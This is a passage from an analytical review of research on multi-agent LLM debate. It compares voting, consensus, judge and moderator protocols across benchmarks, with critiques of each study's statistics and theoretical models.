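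Kaesberg's master's thesis carries the date December 2024 and appeared online in 2026. It reports the same runs, so it does not confirm the paper independently, but it includes a seventh test that the paper omits. This is a set of 252 hard mathematics problems, which the thesis classes with the reasoning tests. With the 70B model, consensus scored 23.2% on it and voting 12.0%, the opposite of what the recommendation predicts. Including this test cuts voting's average lead on reasoning with the 70B model from 4.4 points to 0.5. Over all seven tests, voting and consensus then both average 56.4, against 60.3 for one agent. (One of the thesis's summary points also states the main finding the wrong way round, with voting better on knowledge and consensus on logic.)

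The published figures do not include flip rates. On StrategyQA with the 70B model, where voting and consensus are both about 80% accurate, the flip rate could be as high as 40%.

### What else changed with the protocol

Voting groups talked for longer than consensus groups in Kaesberg and colleagues' experiments, although the researchers say they changed only the decision protocol. Voting groups took an average of 3.38 rounds to reach a decision, and consensus groups took 1.42. These averages match the round counts for the 8B model on MMLU, but only if approval voting is included. Without it, the voting average is about 3.06, barely above the three rounds that the designers imposed.

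Under majority consensus, 80% of the MMLU discussions ended in the first round, when the other agents agreed with the first agent's answer. This may be why the consensus scores on MMLU are within three points of the one-agent scores for both models. The voting groups had two extra rounds before the vote, so a difference between voting and consensus could come from the vote or from those rounds. A fairer comparison would give both kinds of group the same number of rounds. The extra rounds also add computing time. The thesis estimates that voting took about 15 times as much computing time as one agent and consensus about five times, though its timings include time spent waiting in a queue.

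Voting and consensus also differ in how the final answer is extracted. In a consensus group, the answer comes from the last agent, whose most recent message may contain little more than a statement of agreement. Under the printed extraction prompt, an agent must extract the solution from its own previous response, or copy that response unchanged if it contains no solution. A group can therefore agree on the right answer but submit a sentence that a scoring program cannot use.

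Voting groups use the same extraction prompt, but they extract three solutions and then choose among them. On the choir question, all three agents agreed on the Southampton Philharmonic Choir in every round, but when each wrote out its final solution, the choir conductor gave the Southampton Choral Society. All three agents then voted for the journalist's solution, which was correct. In a consensus group, the conductor's error would have become the group's answer if the conductor had been the last agent. Choosing among three solutions may also explain how voting avoided the formatting failure on MuSR, where one usable solution would have been enough.

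Extraction may also explain the SQuAD gap, which is 13.1 points with the 8B model and 13.5 with the 70B model. Voting did better on questions that the passage answers, while consensus did better on unanswerable ones, and more so with a stricter threshold. Kaesberg and colleagues attribute consensus's advantage to the repeated checks it requires. In one of their examples, the passage says that biodiversity supports the availability of medicinal resources, but the question asks about economic resources. The passage doesn't answer that question, but all three agents in a voting group missed the changed word.

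With the 70B model, however, 87% to 98% of consensus discussions on SQuAD ended after one round, which leaves little time for repeated checks. These groups also scored 11.6 points below a single agent. A simpler explanation is that consensus groups answer "unknown" more often, which helps on unanswerable questions and hurts on the rest. Which protocol scores higher overall would then depend on the mix of questions. Kaesberg attributes voting's higher total to the sample having more answerable questions than unanswerable ones.

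The 70B results suggest the same. On the five tests where agents choose from fixed options, voting and consensus differ by at most 2.6 points. On the two tests where agents write the answer themselves, voting leads by 13.5 points on SQuAD and consensus leads by 11.2 on mathematics. Extraction can go wrong in more ways when answers are free text, but this cannot fully explain the gaps, because nothing in the extraction step explains why voting is less than half as accurate as a single agent on mathematics.

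With three agents, "more than half" and "more than 66%" both mean two agents, so majority and supermajority consensus should be the same protocol, and any difference between their scores indicates how noisy the results are. Similar shares of the 8B model's MMLU discussions end in the first round under the two protocols (80.0% and 79.3%). Yet their scores differ by 1.75 points on average with each model, and by as much as 3.9 points on SQuAD with the 70B model. If the program follows the stated thresholds, those differences are due to chance. Averages over several protocols vary less by chance than single scores, so the 8B model's 2.8-point advantage for consensus on knowledge tasks may be real. The 70B model's 0.7-point advantage is too small to distinguish from chance.

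### Why approval voting could not decide

Under approval voting, the Llama agents tended to approve most of the solutions. With the 8B model on MMLU, 27% of the discussions produced a winner at the first vote and 14% at the second. The remaining 59% reached the five-round limit without a winner. Simple voting produced a winner at the first vote in 99% of discussions.

The agreeableness of the agents, which Kaesberg and colleagues blame for ties under approval voting, may be only part of the cause. The ballots list three numbered solutions, one from each agent, and the published procedure has no step that merges equivalent solutions. In the printed example of ranked voting, the agents rank three identical answers. Under approval voting, an agent that approves an answer should approve every copy of it, so a group that fully agrees would produce a tie. This fits the results for the 70B model,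 which reached the round limit in 83% to 93% of discussions on the six tests in the paper. The 8B agents reached the limit in only 16% of their discussions of the mathematics problems, where they were probably less likely to write the same answer.

At the limit, the program defaults to the first agent's solution, or to the last agent's according to a later passage of the thesis. Either way, combining approval voting with this default mostly leaves the decision to a single agent.

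That agent did far worse than one agent working alone, though it should have done at least about as well. With the 70B model, approval voting scored 50.2% on MMLU and 24.3 on SQuAD, while a single agent without written reasoning scored 72.7% and 69.5. On StrategyQA, approval voting's standard deviation over the three runs was 13.9 points, compared with 1.4 or less for the other voting protocols. Five rounds of discussion may have led the agents off topic, or the default may return a whole message instead of an extracted answer. The scores are therefore weak evidence about approval voting as a way of counting votes. They do show that the answer used when a vote fails, a setting that is rarely discussed, can decide most cases.

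The description of cumulative voting has a smaller inconsistency. In the text, each agent can distribute up to 25 points, but the printed prompt tells it to distribute 10, and the ballots in the example each add up to 10. This makes no difference if every agent distributes exactly 10 points. But if the program accepts up to 25, an agent that ignored the prompt and distributed 20 would count twice as much as one that distributed 10.

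The other three voting rules (simple, ranked and cumulative) produced similar results, as the recounts in the previous section would suggest. With the 70B model, their scores were within 3.5 points of each other on every test in the paper, and simple voting scored highest of the three on four tests.

### More rounds, more agents and independent drafts

Kaesberg and colleagues also varied discussion length and group size, using simple voting on StrategyQA. Accuracy fell slightly as the number of rounds before the vote increased from one to ten, with an abrupt jump at the tenth round. The thesis describes these results as quite noisy. With three rounds of discussion, accuracy rose slightly as the number of agents increased from one to ten. The researchers conclude that adding agents is better than adding rounds.

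According to the settings in the thesis, the two series also differed in how agents wrote their first answers. All agents in the group-size runs wrote theirs independently, but only the first agent did in the runs with more rounds. Larger groups therefore had more independent drafts to vote on, which would raise accuracy under a plain vote too, so the upward trend may have nothing to do with discussion.

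Agents seem to do better when they draft answers independently. In the usual procedure, later agents mostly polished the first agent's answer and seldom proposed their own. When every agent had to draft an answer before reading the others, mean accuracy on StrategyQA rose from 58.3% to 62.8%. The thesis reports this gain as 4.5 points, but the paper reports 3.3 for the same two means. Most protocols improved, especially simple and ranked voting, but majority consensus did not.

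A stricter version, called Collective Improvement, combines independent drafts with a simultaneous format. Its accuracy was 65.7%, 7.4 points above the baseline. It works only when a vote or a judge decides the final answer, because the consensus protocols need agents to speak in turn so that each can agree with the previous message.

The baseline of 58.3% is close to the 8B model's usual score on StrategyQA, and that model's scores with voting and consensus on the same test differ by 0.2 points. So on this test, whether the agents started independently mattered much more than whether they voted or sought consensus.

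Two prompt changes meant to make answers more varied did less well. Telling agents to respond critically raised accuracy by 1.1 points, and forbidding them to share their final solutions lowered it by 6.4 points. Accuracy tended to rise as the agents' final answers became less similar. But the critical prompt made answers as varied as Collective Improvement did (similarity scores of 0.843 and 0.845) and brought only a small part of the gain, so variety evidently helps less when it comes from making agents disagree than when it comes from independent work.

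### A judge in place of the vote

The thesis also tests replacing the vote on the three final solutions with a chair, which it calls a judge. The judge is a new agent without an expert role. Everything before this last step is the same, so comparing the judge with voting isolates the effect of that step better than comparing voting with consensus does.

With the 70B model, the judge averaged 57.9 over the seven tests, 1.5 points above voting. Its lead was largest on mathematics (19.2% against 12.0%) and MuSR (64.2% against 59.6%), but it trailed voting by 4.2 points on SQuAD. With the 8B model, the two averages were within half a point. The mathematics result suggests that voting's poor score there comes partly from the vote itself, because the judge worked from the same kind of discussion and solutions. However, unlike a voter, the judge can also solve the problem again.

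The judge is instructed to combine the solutions into a single answer, which can lead it to include a wrong answer alongside the correct one. On the choir question, two agents correctly answered the Philharmonic Choir and one answered the Choral Society, but the judge named both.

Voters can make a worse mistake, because a separate ballot gives them another chance to defer to whoever sounds most expert. In one discussion, the question was where enclitics (short unstressed words) must appear in an English sentence, but the passage described only Czech. Two of the three agents correctly wrote "unknown" as their final solution. The third, a linguist, confidently gave a rule for English. All three then voted for the linguist's solution. If the program had counted the final solutions instead, as Choi and colleagues do, the correct answer would have won by two to one.

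Giving the voters or the judge more information at this stage changed little. Kaesberg tried naming the author of each solution, adding confidence scores, supplying facts from Wikipedia and showing the whole discussion. The resulting scores were all within one standard deviation of each other.

A single agent was less likely to challenge the group's decision afterwards if it could see the discussion history. Agents that saw only the decision challenged it in about 20% of cases, and in about 70% on StrategyQA. With the history, the rate fell to around 10%. Kaesberg takes this to mean that the history helps agents understand the reasoning. It could equally mean that agreement among three agents is persuasive whether or not they are right. New answers after a challenge made no real difference to scores on the knowledge tests and slightly lowered them on StrategyQA and SQuAD.

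### Voting and consensus on legal questions

The legal study *L-MAD* repeats the comparison with newer models and a similar procedure. Its agents read articles of the Japanese Civil Code and decide whether the articles support a given statement. The study compares ranked voting with one form of consensus, which requires unanimity but accepts a supermajority at the round limit. It runs each protocol three times on 264 questions from three years of a competition.

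The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three years. "One agent" answers directly, without worked examples, and "plain vote" is the majority answer from three independent samples.

| Model | One agent | Plain vote | Consensus | Ranked voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9 | 80.7 | 88.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 90.0 | 88.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6 | 83.0 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
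| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9 | 73.1 | 64.5 | 68.5 |

Consensus scores 3.7 and 3.4 points higher than voting with the two larger models, but 2.1 and 4.0 points lower with the two smaller ones. *L-MAD* argues that pressure to agree leads stronger models to a better answer because they can find errors in each other's arguments. Weaker models, it argues, adopt the first line of reasoning they read, so voting helps by keeping their reasoning independent.

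The one-agent scores do not fit well with the explanation that a model's ability at the task decides which protocol works better for it. Working alone, Qwen3-8B is slightly more accurate than Qwen3-30B-A3B, yet voting works better for Qwen3-8B and consensus for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some other property that comes with size could still be responsible, but four models are too few to identify it.

Some of the gaps are also weakly supported. A lead of 3.7 points is about ten questions out of 264, and the standard deviation of voting with that model is 3.2 points. With Llama 3.1 8B, nearly all of voting's lead comes from one year's questions, on which voting scored 65.1% and consensus 54.1%. In the other two years, the differences were 1.2 points and zero. Consensus's lead with Qwen3-30B-A3B is better supported because it appears in all three years.

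The debate beat the plain vote with only two of the four models, and even that comparison favoured the debate. The researchers set the temperature to 0.1, at which three samples from one model are likely to be nearly identical, so voting among them would probably add little.

The agents' roles are also unclear. The description of the method has three automatically generated experts, as in the earlier study, but the appendix lists a judge and two lawyers, one who must prove that the article supports the statement and one who must prove that it does not. With opposed lawyers, the judge alone could decide a vote, and unanimity would require one lawyer to abandon its assigned side. The printed discussions, in which three agents often agree immediately, look more like discussions among the generated experts.

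### Whether the findings fit together

Neither study's advice fits the other's results. The legal questions come with the text of the relevant articles, so they resemble the reasoning tests of Kaesberg and colleagues, who advise voting for such tasks. But voting loses to consensus with both larger models. If law counts as a knowledge task instead, consensus should win with every model, but it loses with both 8B models. The legal results suggest voting for small models and consensus for larger ones, but in Kaesberg and colleagues' study, Llama 3 8B did better under consensus on all three knowledge tests, and Llama 3 70B did far better under voting on SQuAD.

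A combined rule that uses voting when small models do reasoning tasks, and consensus otherwise, would fit more of the results. But this rule was chosen after seeing the results, and it still doesn't fit the 70B model's results on SQuAD. Its support among the 8B results in the earlier study comes almost entirely from MuSR and SQuAD, the two tests on which the extracted answers are most suspect.

The two studies are easier to reconcile on the size of the effect than on its direction. On questions with fixed options, the gap between voting and consensus is below five points in both studies and with all six models, except on MuSR with the 8B model. Which protocol is more accurate varies, and neither the type of task nor the size of the model predicts it reliably. For such questions, a designer has little reason to expect a large gain in accuracy from switching protocols, and could reasonably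 choose consensus for its lower cost.

The studies do agree that accuracy can fall as discussions get longer. *L-MAD* varied the number of agents from two to five and the number of rounds from one to five, using Qwen3-8B and ranked voting. Accuracy rose modestly with more agents but fell with more rounds, as it had on StrategyQA. In one example, all three agents correctly answer yes in the first round. In the second, one agent objects that the statement includes "unless the contract provides otherwise" but the article does not, and the other two also switch to the wrong answer. A consensus protocol that stopped at the first unanimous round would have kept the correct answer.

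Voting also has the advantage that a split vote shows a question may be hard. Accuracy does not measure this benefit. *L-MAD* reports that, for models it calls mid-tier, unanimous votes were right about 70% of the time and split votes, about a quarter of the total, only 48% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, 48% is no better than a coin toss, so an operator could send those cases to a person. When a group must talk until it agrees, its final decision does not show any earlier disagreement.

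## The number of rounds and who sees whose answers

Longer discussions slightly lowered accuracy in both studies above, but neither study compared the results with a vote on the same agents' first answers to see whether discussion had helped at all. Choi and colleagues did, and in most of their tests the initial vote was at least as accurate as the debate. They also give a mathematical argument for expecting this, while another group has a theorem that supports the opposite conclusion. The two groups differ on whether a correct answer persuades agents more than a wrong one does.

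### Three layouts compared with the initial vote

Choi and colleagues gave five copies of one model seven tests: 100 arithmetic problems, GSM8K, the medicine and formal logic questions from MMLU, the everyday reasoning tests HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, and HH-RLHF, where the model picks the more helpful or less harmful of two texts. The agents debated for two, three or five rounds in one of three layouts. In the full layout, every agent sees all the others' latest answers. In the sparse layout, the agents form a ring and each sees only its neighbours' answers. In the central layout, one agent reads the others' answers and writes an updated answer each round.

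The table gives the average accuracy over the seven tests, in per cent.

| Layout | Qwen2.5-7B, 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | Llama 3.1 8B, 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 73.8 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Sparse | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 67.9 | 67.5 |
| Central | 65.5 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 60.9 | 60.5 | 56.7 |

The initial vote scored 76.9% with Qwen and 72.4% with Llama, higher than any of these debates. A single agent scored 72.0% with Qwen and 62.0% with Llama, higher than some of the debates. More rounds lowered accuracy in the full and sparse layouts, and accuracy differed little between the two.

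With Qwen, the vote's lead comes entirely from arithmetic and GSM8K. On arithmetic, the initial vote got 99% of the problems right. Debate in the full layout got 76% after two rounds and 67% after five, and debate in the central layout got 43% after two. On the other five tests, two rounds in the full layout averaged 70.3% and the initial vote 69.1%. That small lead for debate means little, because two of the published tables give different scores for the same debate on formal logic, 55.6% and 52.4%. With Llama, the vote leads even on those five tests, by 1.4 points over the full layout and 8.2 over the central one.

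The gap between the full layout and the initial vote was smaller with stronger models. With Qwen2.5-32B, the two were within a percentage point of each other on both tests that Choi and colleagues ran, GSM8K and HellaSwag. With three GPT-4 agents, they were within 1.6 points on all four tests. When agents had different roles (all were copies of Qwen2.5-7B), two rounds in the full layout scored 84.2% on medicine, compared with 82.4% for the vote, a difference of five questions. On GSM8K, the full layout scored 80.3% and the vote 93.7%.

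### Why arithmetic and the central layout did so badly

Choi and colleagues also report the agents' average accuracy after each round in the full layout, before any vote. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent working alone was right 81% of the time. Average accuracy was 54% after the agents first read each other's answers and 49% after the second exchange, and it stayed roughly there in later rounds.

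The agents probably did not talk each other into the same mistakes. If they had, a vote among them would have been no more accurate than the average agent. After two rounds, the vote was right on 76% of the problems and the average agent on 49%, so the failures must have been scattered. This would happen if many responses contained unrelated errors or no readable answer. Responses were limited to 512 tokens, with the final answer at the end, so an agent that discussed its peers' work at length could have run out of space. This explanation is a guess, but the GSM8K scores are odd in a similar way. Qwen2.5-32B scored 75.7% alone, well below the much smaller 7B model's 87.1%.

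Scattered failures would also explain the central layout's results, which Choi and colleagues do not account for. After two rounds in the full layout, the average individual agent was right on 64.9% of questions with Qwen and 61.1% with Llama, averaged over the seven tests. The central layout scored 65.5% and 60.9%. That layout is more or less one agent that has read the others' answers, and it seems to perform like one. The other layouts end with a vote that cancels many individual failures, and the central layout has no such vote.

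### The martingale argument

Choi and colleagues explain the weak results of debate with a model in which an agent's belief is a list of positive numbers, one for each answer option. Call the number for the correct option a and the sum of the list S. To answer, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1) with these numbers as its parameters, then draws an answer from those probabilities. Averaged over the first draw, the chance of a correct answer is

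p = a / S

The agent then reads n answers, including its own, and adds one to an option's number each time that option appears. If c of the n answers are correct, its new chance of being correct is

p′ = (a + c) / (S + n)

Before the answers arrive, c is random. Each answer is correct with a probability equal to its author's own p, so the expected value of c is the sum of those probabilities. Now suppose that the agents it reads are, on average, exactly as likely to be right as it is. Then the expected value of c is np. Since a = Sp, the expected new belief is

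(Sp + np) / (S + n) = p

The expected belief after the round equals the belief before it, which makes the sequence of beliefs a martingale. The same is true of every later round, so in this model adding rounds does not raise an agent's expected accuracy.

Take five identical agents that all see each other and choose between two options, each with belief (3, 2), where the 3 belongs to the correct option. Each is right with probability 3/5, or 0.6. They expect to read three correct answers and two wrong ones, which would make the belief (6, 4), again 0.6. But the actual count varies:

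| Correct answers among the five | Probability | New belief in the correct option | Chance that the next vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 | 16% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 | 32% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 | 68% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 | 84% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 | 94% |

Every agent's belief rises to 0.8 if all five answers are correct and falls to 0.5 if only two are. The possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 0.6.

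Individual decisions can still change often. In this example, the vote after one round differs from the initial vote 30% of the time, with 16% of decisions going from right to wrong and 14% from wrong to right. Most of these changes are due to chance, since two separate initial votes on such a question would differ 43% of the time.

The vote's accuracy also falls slightly, from 68.3% to 66.7%. The theorem concerns only the expected accuracy of an individual agent. Once all five agents have updated on the same answers, an unlucky set of answers misleads all of them together, so the vote corrects fewer errors.

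### What the argument assumes

An agent's expected belief stays the same from one round to the next only if it equals the average belief of the agents it reads. This condition holds for identical agents that all see each other, but Choi and colleagues show that it can fail in a ring. Suppose four agents in a ring all have belief (1, 1), and only agent 1 answers correctly. Agents 1, 2 and 4 see that answer, and their belief in the correct option becomes 0.4, while agent 3's becomes 0.2. In the next round, agent 3's expected belief rises to 0.25 because it reads agents 2 and 4, which are more likely to be right. Agents 2 and 4 read agent 3, and their expected beliefs fall from 0.4 to 0.375. The group's average stays at 0.35. For fully connected groups of different agents, Choi and colleagues prove a similar result about the group's pooled belief, provided that every agent's list of numbers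 has the same sum.

A much stronger assumption is that agents only count answers, so a correct derivation and a confident blunder each add one to the count. Debate brings no expected gain in this model because better arguments have no more influence than worse ones. The theorem is a useful baseline for what exchanging answers does when correct answers have no advantage, so a debate that beats the initial vote must give them one. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that giving more weight to confident answers could do this if confidence goes with correctness.

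As evidence for the model, Choi and colleagues report the average agent's accuracy, which is fairly flat from the first exchange onwards on most tests. However, their series omits the step before that exchange, where Qwen lost 27 points on arithmetic. Qwen's accuracy on formal logic also drifts down, from 49.4% after the first exchange to 40.5% after the fifth. A more direct check on formal logic, using the sparse layout, repeated the next round five times from the same starting point. The average result was within 2.3 points of the starting accuracy for both models in each of three rounds.

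They also tried to make debates more likely to end in the correct answer. To estimate an upper limit, they froze each agent's answer as soon as it was correct, which requires the answer key. After five rounds in the full layout, this raised Qwen's average from 70.8% to 82.9%, six points above the initial vote. Correct answers must therefore appear quite often in debates that end in the wrong decision. Without the answer key, they let agents that agreed with the previous round's majority keep their answers (75.2%), or had each agent adopt the majority answer with a probability of 30% (75.8%). Both rules recovered most of the accuracy lost in the debate, but neither matched the initial vote's 76.9%.

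### A theorem in favour of debate

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) claim to prove that debate increases correctness compared with combining fixed answers. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) restate the proof's assumptions alongside those of Choi and colleagues.

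In this second model, a hidden concept θ determines which responses are likely. One can think of θ as the correct way to understand the question. Once θ is fixed, an agent's next response does not depend further on the question or the discussion. The agents don't know θ, so they infer it from the responses they read, giving each possible θ a weight proportional to

P(θ) × P(question | θ) × P(response 1 | θ) × ... × P(response n | θ)

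The important assumption is that at least one agent starts with a response that fits the true concept better than any other concept. Expected accuracy in the next round is higher with such a response, called a correct seed, than without one. Under some further conditions, the debate's final answer is also more likely to be right than the initial vote.

In an invented example, one agent's evidence outweighs that of four others. Only two concepts are possible, and they start out equally likely. Four agents give the wrong answer with little support, and each response is 1.5 times as likely under the wrong concept as under the true one. Together they favour the wrong concept by 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1. The fifth agent gives a clear derivation that is ten times as likely under the true concept as under the wrong one. The combined odds are then about 2 to 1 for the true concept, a probability of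 66%, although a majority vote would choose the wrong one by 4 to 1. If the derivation counted only as much as any other answer, with a factor of 1.5, the probability of the true concept would be 23%.

The theorems differ because Choi and colleagues treat answers symmetrically, while Hu, Tan and colleagues assume that at least one correct response carries evidence that agents can recognise. The presence of a correct answer isn't enough, since in the (3, 2) example at least one of the five agents answers correctly 99% of the time and the expected gain is still zero. Yoa and colleagues say the two results are compatible and describe different regimes, which seems right.

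The theorem in favour of debate also has weak points. Its first part compares a round that has a seed with one that lacks it, so it does not show that each round improves on the last. The formula also treats every response as separate evidence, so an agent that copies another's mistake makes the mistake look better supported. If wrong answers come with more convincing arguments, the same kind of updating leads the group away from the truth. Training might help. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) models agents that also form a private critique of the discussion, and shows that belief in the correct answer should rise if training aligns this critique with the truth.

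### Gains, losses and newer models

Whether debate helps therefore depends on how often it rescues a correct minority and how often it spoils a correct majority. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, split the difference between debate and the initial vote accordingly:

gain = H × R + M × I − V × L

V is the share of questions that the initial vote gets right. H is the share it gets wrong even though at least one agent had the right answer, and M is the share for which no agent had the right answer. R is the rate at which debate corrects the wrong decisions in H, I is the rate at which it corrects those in M, and L is the rate at which it makes correct decisions wrong.

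If V is 70% and H and M are 15% each, a debate with R = 40%, I = 10% and L = 8% gains 6 + 1.5 − 5.6 = 1.9 points. If L rises to 11%, the gain disappears. The more accurate the initial vote, the less a debate can gain and the more it loses at a given L. On arithmetic, where Qwen's initial vote was 99% accurate, a debate could gain at most one point.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that debate gave no gain over the vote with Qwen2.5-3B, as the martingale model predicts, but a lasting gain with the newer Qwen3-4B. In their main comparison, a vote on 20 independent answers from Qwen3-4B averaged 71.6% over eight sets of questions, and four agents that debated for three rounds averaged 74.8%. Most of that lead comes from one set of 60 questions on morality, where the vote scored 30% and the debate 50%. Without that set, the lead is 0.8 points. This is some evidence that newer models can gain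 from debate, but it doesn't show a general advantage.

### Correct answers lost in debate

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) examined how debate can lower accuracy in groups of three agents, which ran either the same model or different models. The agents debated for two rounds, and each saw the others' responses. The models were, from strongest to weakest, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent for the initial vote and then for the vote after debate, averaged over five runs of 100 questions.

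| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
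| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. Many of the changes are no larger than the standard errors of about 1 to 4 points, but the drops of 7 to 12 points in groups with Mistral are too large to dismiss as noise. The results for the three uniform groups are consistent with the idea that stronger models lose less, since the GPT group's accuracy changed by less than a point on each test.

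Mixed groups gained most where one GPT agent faced weaker models that had outvoted it, as in the group with two Llama agents on GSM8K. Hu, Tan and colleagues' theorem describes this kind of rescue of a correct minority. The group with two Mistral agents showed no such rescue, but its initial vote already favoured GPT. Mistral alone solves 34% of GSM8K problems, so two or more of the three agents can be right on at most 68% of them. Yet the initial vote scored 90.2%, so either GPT's answer must usually have won when no two agents agreed, or the program must have discarded many unreadable Mistral answers. GPT alone scored 74.8%, 82.6% and 93.2% on the three tests, so even the successful debates barely improved on the strongest member.

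Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual agents and found that more changed from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. Accuracy in these groups therefore fell on average, which the martingale model does not predict. Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues take this as evidence of social influence, but an agent that reasonably treated its peers' answers as evidence, rather than conforming, would also change its mind most often when both peers disagreed with it.

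They then told the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. This didn't noticeably reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them.

Much of the loss can occur in the first round. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), a study of models that evaluate other models' answers, finds that debate significantly amplifies the judges' biases in the first round, with little sign of recovery afterwards. Qwen's arithmetic results followed the same pattern. If this is typical, cutting a debate from five rounds to two avoids only part of the harm, and deciding whether to hold a debate matters more than deciding how long it should run.

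### Deciding when to debate and when to stop

Yoa and colleagues built a system, LASE, that decides how much discussion each question gets. One agent, the leader, answers alone, and a program checks the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. If the model was confident, that answer is final. Otherwise another agent challenges it and the leader revises. If the leader is still unsure, a supporting agent comments and the leader revises again, with an expert agent as a last resort. The process stops as soon as the leader is confident, and there is no vote.

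The table compares LASE with a vote on seven independent answers and with three agents that debate for two rounds and then vote. It shows accuracy in per cent, with thousands of tokens per question in brackets. MATH-500 contains mathematics problems of mixed difficulty, "hardest MATH" contains only problems from the most difficult level, and GSM-Symbolic is a reworked version of GSM8K.

| Model and test | One agent | Vote of seven | Debate | LASE |
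|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MATH-500 | 80.0 (0.7) | 86.4 (5.2) | 74.8 (11.8) | 87.2 (1.1) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, hardest MATH | 55.7 (1.0) | 56.7 (7.4) | 56.0 (20.3) | 57.1 (1.8) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GSM-Symbolic | 88.4 (0.4) | 91.2 (2.6) | 88.6 (5.6) | 93.4 (0.4) |
| GPT-4.1-mini, MATH-500 | 73.0 (1.0) | 73.8 (7.3) | 73.8 (16.1) | 74.2 (1.8) |
| GPT-4.1-mini, hardest MATH | 79.8 (1.6) | 84.7 (11.7) | 86.4 (29.1) | 86.6 (2.6) |
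| GPT-4.1-mini, GSM-Symbolic | 94.4 (0.3) | 94.8 (2.4) | 93.2 (5.9) | 94.8 (0.5) |

LASE was at most 2.2 points more accurate than the vote, but it used at most a quarter of the tokens. Ordinary debate used more than twice as many tokens as the vote and beat it in only one of the six rows. Yoa and colleagues also ran LASE five times per question on MATH-500 with Gemini and took a vote over the five answers. This scored 88.0%, compared with 86.4% for the vote of seven, and used about as many tokens.

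Two problems may make the accuracy figures less reliable. GPT-4.1-mini scored higher on the hardest problems than on the mixed set, which suggests the scoring on MATH-500 rejected some correct answers. LASE's other agents also had varied prompts and temperatures, so the protocol was not the only difference. The saving in tokens is much too large for either problem to explain.

Yoa and colleagues prove that LASE beats the leader alone by at least P(U) × ρ × δ, where P(U) is the share of questions on which the leader is unsure, ρ is the chance that another agent then supplies a correct seed, and δ is the increase in accuracy that a seed brings. If these were 20%, 50% and 30 percentage points, the gain would be at least 3 points. But they assume that consulting other agents does no harm when none of them has a correct seed, and the losses that Wynn and colleagues found make this doubtful. The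 confidence check also misses some errors. On MATH-500, 85.5% of answers in the most confident group were right, so about one in seven was wrong and would never reach a second agent.

In *Meta-Moderator* (Hu, Wan and colleagues, 2026), two agents debate for up to five rounds, and a trained moderator decides when to stop. After each round, the moderator reads the question and the agents' current responses, then either asks for another round or ends the debate and writes the final answer. Hu, Wan and colleagues trained the moderator by reinforcement learning on debates about 1,000 questions from GSM8K and MMLU. They rewarded it for using the required format, for continuing while neither agent had the right answer and stopping once at least one did, and for giving the right answer itself.

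They compared it with other ways of ending the same kind of debate. The figures are average percentages across GSM8K, MMLU, StrategyQA, MATH-500 and AMC (83 competition problems).

| How the decision is made | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, reasoning in writing, no debate | 52.8 | 51.7 |
| Majority vote after debate | 52.0 | 53.5 |
| Stop at consensus | 53.1 | 53.5 |
| Judge | 52.8 | 58.1 |
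| Moderator, untrained | 52.7 | 56.5 |
| Moderator, trained | 57.3 | 60.8 |

Training raised the average by more than four points with both models, and the gains extended to tests outside the training data. The comparison with voting is less informative, because a vote between two agents is either unanimous or tied. With Qwen, voting and stopping at consensus gave the same scores on four of the five tests.

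Formatting may also account for part of the moderator's lead. With Qwen, over three quarters of the moderator's advantage over the judge comes from MATH-500, where the moderator scored 29.4% and the judge 19.0%. The vote scored 14.4% on MATH-500 but 26.5% on AMC, which is odd because AMC is a set of competition problems. This suggests that the program failed to read many correct answers on MATH-500. A moderator rewarded for readable answers would avoid some of those failures without judging the debate any better.

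The moderator also adds computation. A debate that runs to the limit needs 12 responses from the two agents, counting their first answers, and six from the moderator. A designer could instead take a vote on 18 independent answers, and comparing the debate with that vote would show whether the debate was worthwhile.

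## Answering at the same time or in turn

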